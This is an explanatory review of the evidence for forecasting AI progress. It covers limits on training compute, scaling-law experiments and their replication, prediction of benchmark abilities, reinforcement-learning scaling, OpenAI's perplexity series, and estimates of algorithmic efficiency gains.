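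Epoch AI thought the main obstacles to making more chips were high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and the advanced packaging that joins the two. It projected that chip production would grow 30–100% a year. Its central estimate was that one developer could devote the equivalent of 100 million H100s to a single training run, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

Epoch AI's data estimate adds images and video to text. It assumes that the internet holds about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video, and that each image or second of video is worth about 22 tokens of text. This would roughly double the stock of data, but each image or second could be worth anywhere from 2 to 290 tokens. Since the compute that a dataset can support grows with the square of its size, a fiftyfold uncertainty about data becomes a 2,500-fold uncertainty about compute.

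Latency limits the size of a training run because a model learns from its data in batches and has to finish one before starting the next. Suppose data centres across the United States need 0.11 seconds to exchange results after each batch. In 300 days they can process at most 240 million batches. At 60 million tokens per batch, which is what GPT-4 reportedly used, that is 1.4 × 10¹⁶ tokens, enough for a run of about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. Delays between the chips inside a data centre impose a similar limit. Larger batches would raise the limit, but beyond some size the model learns little more from each one.

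| Limit | Expected supply by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several US sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400–20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | batch times on current networks | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

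Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible, and that power would limit training first, followed by chips. Its estimated ranges for power, chips and data all start below that level, so a shortfall would not be surprising, but it need not change a forecast much. At fourfold growth a year, a run ten times smaller would be only about 20 months behind the trend.

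The conclusion also depends on how a leading developer divides its compute. Epoch AI assumed that 80% would be available for training new models. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* describes AI power use as split about equally between training, experiments and serving users. If only a third of the compute were available for training, the largest run would be 2.4 times smaller, and a run of the originally projected size would come seven or eight months later.

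A study like this gives an upper bound on growth only if it covers every limit. It cannot show that growth will reach that bound, because that also depends on whether someone pays for it. Epoch AI expected the necessary cluster to cost hundreds of billions of dollars and explicitly left open whether any company or government would spend that much.

### Money and the evidence since 2024

In *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, Epoch AI projected that the largest training run of 2030 would use about 10²⁹ FLOP, on a cluster costing about $200 billion and drawing about 10 gigawatts. The 2024 study had estimated a lower power requirement for a larger run, partly because it assumed that runs would become much longer. By 2025, runs had reportedly settled at about two months.

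Epoch AI argued that revenue from AI could pay for this growth. Leading developers' revenue had been growing two- to threefold a year and would reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 if that continued. Investing even trillions of dollars might be sensible if AI could replace much human labour, since the world's workers earn about $60 trillion a year. But Epoch AI considered investment a key uncertainty, and said that regulation, an economic downturn or war could end the trend.

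Training compute, like OpenAI's and Anthropic's total compute, cannot grow faster than the world's supply of chips for long. According to Epoch AI's report, a frontier run used about 2.5% of installed AI computing capacity. That capacity was growing 2.3× a year, while training compute grew 4–5×. Epoch AI concluded that this left room for growth, but if the length of runs stays the same, the share would rise to about 40% in five years if training compute grows 4× a year, and would pass 100% if it grows 5× a year.

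Larger projects also require earlier commitments. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, but Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives one to three years for very large data centres, and four to five for Meta's Hyperion. Investors would have to commit to the next site before they had seen what the last one achieved. But Hyperion now seems to be ahead of that schedule. The article gave a date of late 2029 or 2030, whereas under the newer construction timetable Hyperion would become the world's largest AI data centre in January 2028.

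By 2026, the supply of chips had grown about as fast as the 2024 study projected. The study expected chip production to rise 30–100% a year and each year's chips to be 44% faster than the last, which implies that new computing capacity would grow 1.9–2.9× a year. The actual rate since 2024, about 2.5×, is in the upper half of that range. Memory and packaging may still be scarce, but they have not held output below the projection. Google's chips contributed to the recent growth. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second, reaching 2 million H100-equivalents.

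There is less evidence about power. OpenAI tripled its rented capacity in 2025, to 1.9 gigawatts, so electricity was not yet preventing rapid growth. But that total covers everything OpenAI does, and it is still far below the 6 to 10 gigawatts that a single training run might need in 2030.

Spending has so far risen faster than sceptics of the 2024 study might have expected. Five technology companies spent $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than the projected price of the 2030 cluster, although the money went to many sites and uses. Like any exponential growth in spending, growth at that quarter's rate can't last for long.

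Demand for inference could help or hinder training. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to generate them, and chip rental prices were rising. Customers who pay for tokens give developers a reason to build more data centres, but their demand also makes it more expensive to reserve chips for training.

Epoch AI argued in *AI in 2030* that developers would use similar amounts of compute for training and inference, because a better-trained model needs less inference to do the same work. For example, if ten times as much training compute reduced inference compute by 90%, a developer using 1 unit for training and 100 for inference could get the same results with 10 units of each. This is a good reason to expect that inference won't displace training altogether. The argument is weaker for a temporary compute shortage, when a company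 may prefer to serve its existing customers.

### What a slowdown would do to AI capabilities

A ceiling on compute affects a forecast of transformative AI only by limiting what AI systems can do. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) modelled this effect in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measured capability by METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do the tasks that a model completes at a given success rate. The horizon at a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

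In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, A × C, where C is training compute and A is the gain from better algorithms. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which take compute E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ sets how much additional experiments help, and β sets how quickly further improvements become harder to find. When E grows at a steady rate, A settles into growing at λ/β times that rate. If training and experiments keep constant shares of a developer's research compute, then

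growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1% and algorithms stay the same. Growth here means the slope on a logarithmic plot. If the growth of compute halves, so does the growth of the horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues checked whether γ is constant by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. On logarithmic axes, the points lay close to straight lines with similar slopes, though the lines flattened somewhat at the top. The researchers call the result consistent with their theory but not decisive.

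For the forecast, they used OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, which the news site The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that hardware would keep getting cheaper at its past rate, and that compute would keep growing after 2030 at its 2029–2030 rate. Under these assumptions, OpenAI's compute grows at about the historical pace until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI systems then reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029, as they would if the old trend continued. At 80% reliability the delay is seven years, because systems reach that milestone later, so more of the progress towards it falls in the slow period.

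Much of the delay comes from the assumption that algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute. Slower compute growth therefore limits both the size of training runs and the number of experiments. If algorithms instead kept improving at their old rate, halving compute growth would reduce horizon growth by only about a quarter, using the researchers' figure of 0.95 for λ/β. They also tried a version in which algorithmic progress depends partly on human researchers and partly on experimental compute. In that version, halving compute growth reduced horizon growth by about 45%.

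The same assumption rules out the possibility that AI systems could do the work of researchers and find better algorithms without more compute. If they could, the horizon could keep growing quickly after spending slowed. However, if the flattening in the Llama and Qwen results is real, the delays are longer. A one-week horizon at 50% reliability would then come seven years late instead of two.

The 2033 date also depends on OpenAI's budget plans as of 2025. OpenAI can revise them, and other developers may spend more. Both the 2029 and 2033 dates would be earlier if time horizons grew faster than they did between 2019 and 2025.

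## Training experiments and scaling laws

AI models improved as the inputs to their training grew, but researchers can't tell from historical records alone how much each input contributed, because model designs and training methods changed in the same years. They therefore run controlled experiments, training many models of the same design while varying only model size and the amount of training text. They measure how well each model predicts text it has not seen, then fit a curve to the results. If the curve also holds for larger models, forecasters can use it to estimate performance from projected inputs.

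These experiments measure performance by the loss, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token in the test text. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0. Loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity, so a loss of 1.94 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7.

### The first power laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The text came from web pages that users of the site Reddit had linked to. Loss fell along three power laws, which appear as straight lines when both axes are logarithmic:

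- loss ∝ N^(−0.076), when only the number of parameters N limits performance;
- loss ∝ D^(−0.095), when only the number of training tokens D does;
- loss ∝ C^(−0.050), when compute C is the limit and developers divide it in the best way between model size and data.

Doubling the number of parameters therefore cut the loss by about 5%, and using ten times the compute cut it by about 11%. The shape of the model hardly mattered. When Kaplan and colleagues varied its ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40, the loss changed by only a few percent. This helps forecasters, who rarely know the details of future designs. The trends showed no sign of flattening at the largest scales tested, although the researchers pointed out that they must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

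Kaplan and colleagues also concluded that developers should spend most additional compute on larger models. They recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model about 5.4 times larger but use only 1.9 times as much data. They favored model size even though the exponent for data is larger than the one for parameters. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a larger model needs fewer tokens to reach the same loss. Developers followed the advice and for a while trained ever larger models on roughly 300 billion tokens each.

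### The Chinchilla formula

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) reached a different conclusion about data in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. At DeepMind, they trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They found that developers should increase model size and data in equal proportion, so ten times the compute calls for a model about 3.2 times as large and about 3.2 times as much data.

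The disagreement came partly from the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers lower this rate during training, and a model does best if the rate reaches its lowest point about when training ends. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule whatever the amount of data. When they measured the loss partway through a run, the learning rate was still too high, which made training on less data look worse than it was. Many of their models were also very small, and Hoffmann and colleagues found that the relation bends slightly as models grow.

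Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best division of compute in three ways. They looked for the lowest loss that any run had reached at each level of compute, they compared models of different sizes at nine fixed compute budgets, and they fitted a formula to all the final losses:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the predicted loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
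- A/N^a is the additional loss from the limited size of the model. A sets how large this term is, and a sets how fast it shrinks as N grows.
- B/D^b is the additional loss from limited training data, with B and b playing the same roles.

The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, they give

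L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

If ten times the compute is split evenly between N and D, each grows by a factor of √10. The two shrinking terms fall to 0.056 and 0.118, so the loss is about 1.86. This removes 29% of the loss that scaling can remove, but lowers the total loss by only 4%.

The researchers then trained a model of this size, called Chinchilla. It used about as much compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters but only 300 billion training tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four. This was a real test of the extrapolation, since training Chinchilla took about 200 times as much compute as the largest of the nine fixed budgets. But Hoffmann and colleagues had only these two runs to compare at large scale, and none in between.

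### A replication with different constants

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to repeat the fit. They did not have the original results, so they recovered 245 data points from a chart in the original paper, reading model size and compute from each point's position and loss from its colour. After they excluded five outliers, the formula fitted the other 240 points well, but only with constants different from the published ones.

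The published fit also implied an optimal ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, which conflicted with the ratio of about 20 that the other two methods gave and that Chinchilla itself used. Hoffmann and colleagues reported an uncertainty range so narrow that, by Besiroglu and colleagues' calculation, justifying it would have required about 600,000 training runs.

Most of the poor fit came from rounding. The paper gave b as 0.28 instead of 0.2849, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset of 100 billion tokens. The rest came from the curve-fitting program, which averaged the errors instead of adding them up. The averages were so small that the program stopped before finding the best values. Hoffmann's team confirmed this explanation.

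The two fits give similar losses near the data but imply quite different futures:

| | Published fit | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 |
| a | 0.34 | 0.3478 |
| b | 0.28 | 0.3658 |
| Loss of a model like Chinchilla | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Loss with ten times the compute | 1.86 | 1.92 |
| Compute needed for a loss of 1.85 | 18 times Chinchilla's | about 6,500 times Chinchilla's |

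If some ability required a loss of 1.85 and compute grew 4.5-fold a year, a forecaster using the published constants would expect the ability just under two years after Chinchilla, and one using the corrected constants would expect it almost six years after. The later date isn't reliable either, because the standard error of the corrected E, the estimated floor on loss, is 0.03, about as large as the gap between E and the target. A small error in E has little effect on the loss predicted for the next tenfold increase in compute, but it can greatly change a forecast of when loss will get close to the floor.

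The replication still supports the main finding, because a corrected curve of the same form fits the data better than the original curve. It also supports the advice to scale model size and data together, though less precisely. For training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, the corrected fit is consistent with 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

### From loss to useful tasks

A forecast of loss does little to help forecast transformative AI unless it also predicts what a model can do. OpenAI tested predictions of both loss and capabilities for its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, OpenAI accurately predicted the model's final loss on the company's own code by fitting a power law with a floor to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

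OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems from a benchmark called HumanEval, this time from models with at most a thousandth of the compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions worked well except in the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than expected. In another test, models had to judge whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had got worse at this as they grew, but GPT-4 did very well. These results are impressive, but they come from a single developer using one training method, and outsiders can't check them because OpenAI did not publish the underlying data.

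In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, David Owen (2024) of Epoch AI fitted curves to public results for models from eleven architectures and tested how well the curves predicted the performance of models trained with ten times more compute. The typical error was 6 percentage points for the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks. For individual BIG-Bench tasks it was 18 points, so a predicted score of 50% could easily turn out to be 32% or 68%. The average is easier to predict because errors on single tasks partly cancel. This method is therefore more useful for forecasting how fast AI will improve in general than for forecasting when it will be able to do a particular job.

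Compute is also a poor basis for comparing models from different developers, because some use it more efficiently than others. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) started from benchmark scores instead. They found that a few underlying dimensions account for most of the differences between public models' scores. Within each model family, these dimensions rise steadily with the logarithm of training compute, though the rate differs between families. The researchers used them to predict performance on harder tasks, including GPT-4's on agent tasks, from weaker models' scores on simple benchmarks. The method needs no new training runs, but it does need models that already show some of the ability being predicted.

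### The dispute over sudden jumps

A larger model's performance on a task is hardest to predict from smaller models when they all fail at it. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected many tasks on which models scored at about chance until they reached a certain size, then improved sharply. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that extrapolating the smaller models' scores could not have predicted it.

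Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) objected in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps came largely from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. A model that gets each token right 50% of the time scores 0.1%. At 70% per token it scores about 3%, at 90% about 35%, and at 97% about 74%. Accuracy per token improves gradually, but the score appears to jump. Over 92% of the emergent abilities they counted in BIG-Bench appeared under two scoring rules, one requiring an exact match and the other the right choice from a list. When they gave partial credit for arithmetic, the jumps in GPT-3's results became smooth curves.

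This explains many of the jumps but probably not all. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by loss instead of size. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a threshold, even with smooth scoring. Models of different sizes performed about equally well on a task if they had reached the same loss, which is good evidence that loss measures something relevant.

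The dispute has limited importance for forecasters. Employers usually need the whole answer to be right, so the jump matters to them even if the scoring rule produced it. Giving partial credit can make the jump predictable, but only when small models earn some of that credit.

More recent studies disagree about how often such predictions work. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined published data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found that performance followed the predicted trend closely in only 39% of cases. Small changes, such as measuring loss on a different text, could alter the trend completely. For *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 17 billion parameters with a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters. They found that a simple power law connected compute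 directly to accuracy on several popular benchmarks. Skipping the intermediate forecast of loss gave better predictions, because errors no longer built up over two steps.

The two results are compatible because Krajewski and colleagues controlled the design, the data and the ratio, while Lourie and colleagues looked at what happens when such things vary. A developer can control them within one family of models, but someone forecasting the whole industry ten years ahead cannot and should expect larger errors.

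### Reinforcement learning

All of these formulas describe the initial training on text. Developers have since come to rely heavily on reinforcement learning, for which the loss on ordinary text is the wrong measure. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) ran the first large set of comparable experiments for *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, using over 400,000 chip-hours in total. They measured how often a model solved mathematics problems that it had not trained on, and fitted an S-shaped curve:

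R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^s)

R is the success rate after reinforcement learning with compute C, R₀ is the starting rate, and R_max is the ceiling. M is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and s sets how steep the curve is. If s is 1, training with nine times M achieves 90% of the possible gain, and more compute can add at most the remaining 10%.

The researchers accurately predicted a run's result at 100,000 chip-hours from the early part of the run. Some changes to the method raised the performance ceiling, while many others only affected how fast the model approached it. A method that looked better with little compute could end up worse with a lot, so small experiments are a risky guide unless researchers estimate the ceiling as well as the early gains.

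The study shows that reinforcement learning can be about as predictable as initial training, at least within one run. Each curve levels off for a given model, method and set of problems, so the study doesn't show that gains continue indefinitely. The largest run used only about 0.3% of the chip-hours that Meta needed to train Llama 3.1 405B. The test problems resembled the training problems, so the curves are weak evidence of how far the skill carries over to other work. To project gains from reinforcement learning over several years, a forecaster would have to predict how often developers will find methods or problems that raise the level at which the curves flatten.

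### OpenAI's perplexity series

According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), OpenAI published the perplexity series for its base models on 22 November 2026. The perplexities are not comparable with Chinchilla's losses because OpenAI measured them on its own code.

Pachocki connects particular levels with particular abilities:

| Log-perplexity | What OpenAI associates with it |
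|---|---|
| about 0.99 | fluent conversation (GPT-3.5) |
| about 0.91 | useful step-by-step reasoning (GPT-4) |
| below 0.8 | major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | solutions to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68–0.70 | further transformative capabilities, of unknown kind |

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. He does not specify the first limit. At the rate METR's analysts estimated for the period since February 2026, a developer would go from 0.76 to the 0.68–0.70 window in about five or six months. At the earlier rate, it would take about three years. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and less to AI systems helping with the research.

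The series is valuable because it covers several generations of leading models, and outsiders can rarely test base models. However, Mowshowitz observes that log-perplexity changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. OpenAI's models became far more capable in those years, mostly through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, so someone who judged by this series alone would have wrongly thought that progress had nearly stopped. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning greatly improves a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity.

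Part of the flat stretch may come from a change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens. GPT-4o introduced a new tokenizer, and it is unclear whether the series corrects for this. If the new tokenizer covered the same code with 10% fewer tokens, an equally good model would have an 11% higher loss per token, because each token would carry more information. That would hide some of the progress. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI trends, worries more generally that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of measurement. OpenAI concedes that its test set is small.

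Comparisons between developers are harder still, because most use different tokenizers and test data. Microsoft could make such a comparison only because it uses OpenAI's tokenizer and had access to the test set. Its MAI-2 Base scored 0.819, close to the score of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft's head of AI suggests measuring bits per byte of text instead, which would remove the effect of the tokenizer but not of the test data. Google DeepMind researchers object in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* that a low score doesn't prove that a model is accurate.

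The unknown floor is a more serious problem for forecasting. Pachocki expects improvements in perplexity to look smaller as models approach the floor, while each small improvement brings a larger gain in ability. Moving from 0.76 to 0.69 on OpenAI's code would remove 44% of the remaining avoidable loss if the floor were 0.6, but only 15% if it were 0.3. A straight line through the series gives the same date in both cases, although the gain in ability would probably be very different.

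The relation between loss and ability in OpenAI's table is also untested. Pachocki matched abilities to loss levels after the models existed, and he says it was not clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which level. Mowshowitz points out that the association with mathematics might exist partly because everything about the models was improving over time. To test the relation properly, OpenAI would have to write down what it expects a model at 0.69 to do, then build one and compare.

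Scaling laws are most useful for predicting the loss of a somewhat larger model trained in a familiar way. Loss falls smoothly with scale over the tested range, which in the best cases spans several orders of magnitude, and this is as well established as anything in this field. But even from a perfect forecast of when OpenAI would reach a loss of 0.76, no one could have learned that a model at that level could solve open problems in mathematics. The loss at which AI could replace most researchers or office workers is also unknown.

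## Estimates of algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is the hardest input to measure because developers can count their chips and training tokens but have no comparable figure for how good their methods are. Researchers infer it by comparing how much compute models from different years needed to reach the same result. Anything that lowers the compute needed counts as a gain in these comparisons, including better training data, so the term "algorithmic" is used loosely.

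### How the inference works

Suppose a model from 2022 took 10²⁴ FLOP to train and scored 60% on a test, and a model from 2024 reached the same score with 10²³ FLOP. The training compute needed for that score fell by a factor of 10 in two years, so algorithmic efficiency improved by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, per year.

Two models rarely have the same score. Suppose a 2022 model took 10²⁴ FLOP and scored 60%, and a 2024 model took 5 × 10²³ FLOP and scored 70%. The researcher has to estimate how much compute the 2022 methods would have needed to reach 70%. If ten times the compute adds 10 points, they would have needed 10²⁵ FLOP, and efficiency improved 20-fold in two years, or 4.5× a year. If ten times the compute adds only 5 points, they would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP, and efficiency improved 14× a year. Nobody trained the larger 2022 model, so the result depends heavily on an assumption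 about how it would have performed.

### Estimates from published models

In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown measured how much the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy in image recognition fell between 2012 and 2019. According to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, they re-implemented 15 open-source models and found a 44-fold decline. Efficiency therefore improved about 1.7× a year.

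The choice of target strongly affects the estimate. Epoch AI points out that an easy target makes better algorithms look unimportant, because a little more compute lets an old model reach it. If the target is hard, an old model might need far more compute, so algorithms appear to explain nearly all the progress. A later study of image recognition by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu found a faster rate of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or 2.5×, with an 80% range from 1.8× to 6×. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a forecasting tool, uses an adjusted version of this rate because the methods behind transformative AI might improve at a different pace.

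For language models, the standard estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They took the Chinchilla formula and replaced its parameter count N and token count D with "effective" quantities that grow over time:

N_eff = N × e^(g(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(h(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of the model and Y₀ a reference year. g and h are the rates at which better methods make each parameter and each token more effective. The researchers fitted this to hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, an improvement of roughly 3× a year. The 95% interval, recalculated with newer data, runs from 1.5× to 64×.

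*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares this rate with two similar ones. In 2025, Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, guessed about 4× a year, and a study of falling prices for open models estimated about 3× after adjusting for cheaper hardware. The agreement offers limited reassurance because Amodei's figure is a guess and the prices reflect the cost of running models, not training them.

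The 2024 study also assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Anson Ho, the study's lead author, calls this assumption clearly false in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Parker Whitfill has shown that it could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. For example, if developers with better methods also tend to use more compute, a statistical model can easily attribute the effect of one to the other.

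A newer estimate tries to separate the two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first combined results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score S per model. They then assumed that

S = k × ln C + b

where C is training compute, k is how much the score rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within a family, which share the same methods. They had enough data for only three families, Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6×, a year.

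The estimate therefore depends on 12 models from one company. With k from the first two Llama families, the estimated improvement in efficiency is 4–5× a year, but with k from Llama 3.1 it is about 20×. Ho, Denain and colleagues distrusted the Llama 3.1 figure but found no good reason to exclude it, and gave an overall range of 1× to 50×. They also tracked the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable ones, which raised the central estimate to 9×.

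### Catching up and advancing the frontier

Much higher figures usually describe catch-up progress rather than frontier progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. Frontier progress is the rise, due to better methods, in the highest capability that developers can reach with a given amount of compute.

Catching up to the frontier is probably easier than advancing it. Developers who are catching up know the goal is possible, may know how others achieved it, and can train on an existing model's answers, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of the language model BERT and took 3% as much compute to train, but it depended on BERT having already been trained. The frontier rate is therefore the one to use in forecasting when AI will first become transformative, while the catch-up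 rate is more useful for estimating how soon smaller developers could build such a system afterwards.

In *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher (2025) measured catch-up using Epoch AI's compute estimates and an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of several index scores, he fitted a line through the models that had reached that score with less compute than any before them. The median slope was 16× a year, and an average using weights he chose was nearly 60×.

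The slopes for individual scores ranged from 2× to about 30,000× a year, which suggests that some of them reflect something other than better methods. For example, xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to score 45. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored at least as high with far less estimated compute. The difference arose because Grok 3 had used a lot of compute for its capability, not because methods had improved tenfold in a week. Anson Ho gives a similar example: GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month later with a fifth of the compute. Extrapolated over a year, that would imply progress of 5¹² times, or about 244 million times.

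A commenter on Scher's post attributed the high result to Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the median was still 16× and the weighted average fell only to 44×. The commenter withdrew that objection but kept others, including that developers tune newer models to the benchmarks. Newer models also use more compute when they answer, which training compute doesn't include. These are good reasons to prefer the median and to treat even that as somewhat high. Scher's overall guess was 20×, with an 80% range from 2× to 200×.

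Scher also predicted that by 29 September 2026, some model would score 65 on the index with about a twentieth of the training compute used for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. That Chinese model scored 65.9 in September 2025 after about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. The commenter expected about a thirteenth of that compute, so the two disagreed less about future scores than about whether scores overstate progress. A fair check would have to use the 2025 version of the index, since Scher expected its mix of tests to change.

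### Retraining models with older methods

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by training comparable models themselves. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which innovations produced the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 study had estimated for 2012–2023. They ran ablations on a small language model with 3.6 million parameters and modern components, replacing one component at a time with an older version and measuring how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

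The individual gains were small. According to the revised version of the paper, a better way of encoding word order improved efficiency by a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function (the simple calculation each unit applies to its input) improved it by 1.17. Moving a step that keeps the model's internal values in a stable range improved it by 1.87. The choice among common learning-rate schedules made less than 5% difference.

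Multiplying such gains overstates their combined effect. Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components at once to approximate an early transformer, the 2017 design from which today's language models descend. Based on the separate tests, the modern components should have saved a factor of 3.55, but they saved only a factor of 1.33. Each old component performs especially badly when everything around it is new. The researchers compare this to a Model T engine, which might perform worse in a modern car than it did in the Model T.

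The experiments also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, a leading kind of language model before 2017. At small scale, all the changes together reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Including generous estimates from other studies for better data, better tokenizers, and models that use only part of the network for each token raised the total to about 76. The historical estimate was still almost 300 times larger.

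Most of the missing gain appears only at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained models of many sizes and fitted power laws to the part of the loss above an assumed floor of 1.9:

- LSTM: loss above the floor ∝ C^(−0.067)
- early transformer: loss above the floor ∝ C^(−0.089)
- modern transformer: loss above the floor ∝ C^(−0.093)

The transformers have larger exponents, so their loss falls faster as compute grows. When an early transformer gets ten times as much compute, an LSTM needs 10^(0.089/0.067), or about 21 times as much, to match the improvement. The transformer's advantage roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. The modern transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9 at a loss it could reach with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, and by a factor of 29 at a lower loss that took it roughly 30 times as much compute. The changes to transformers since 2017 hardly affected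 the exponent.

The researchers extrapolated these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical amount of compute for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, replacing LSTMs with early transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. Following Hoffmann and colleagues' advice on dividing compute between model size and data, instead of Kaplan and colleagues', reduced it by a further factor of 3.7, and all other changes reduced it by a factor of 2.6. The total gain is about 3,360-fold, and the two changes whose benefits grow with scale account for 88% of it, measured in orders of magnitude. Over eleven years, the total gain averages 2.1× a year, compared with 2.5× for the historical total of 22,000-fold.

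The factor of 3.7 comes from the published Chinchilla constants, which Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected. The corrected constants give about 2.4. The total does not change, because the researchers measured the whole gain from LSTMs to well-balanced transformers and used the formula only to divide it into two steps.

The extrapolation is a larger concern, because the largest transformer had 29 million parameters and the researchers extended the LSTM curve by about five orders of magnitude. With the result at 10¹⁶ FLOP held fixed, varying the difference between the exponents by 25% in either direction gives totals from 485 to 35,860. LSTMs might also have done better if anyone had spent years working out how to train very large ones. Although the experiments are good evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, they are weak evidence of how large it became.

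### The contribution of better data

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same text, so they could not measure gains from better data. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that better data accounts for most of the apparent algorithmic progress. Developers moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they cared about. Millidge thinks new algorithms have recently begun to contribute more, partly because reinforcement learning started to work, but notes that reinforcement learning also depended on better data, which had made models good enough to learn from their own attempts.

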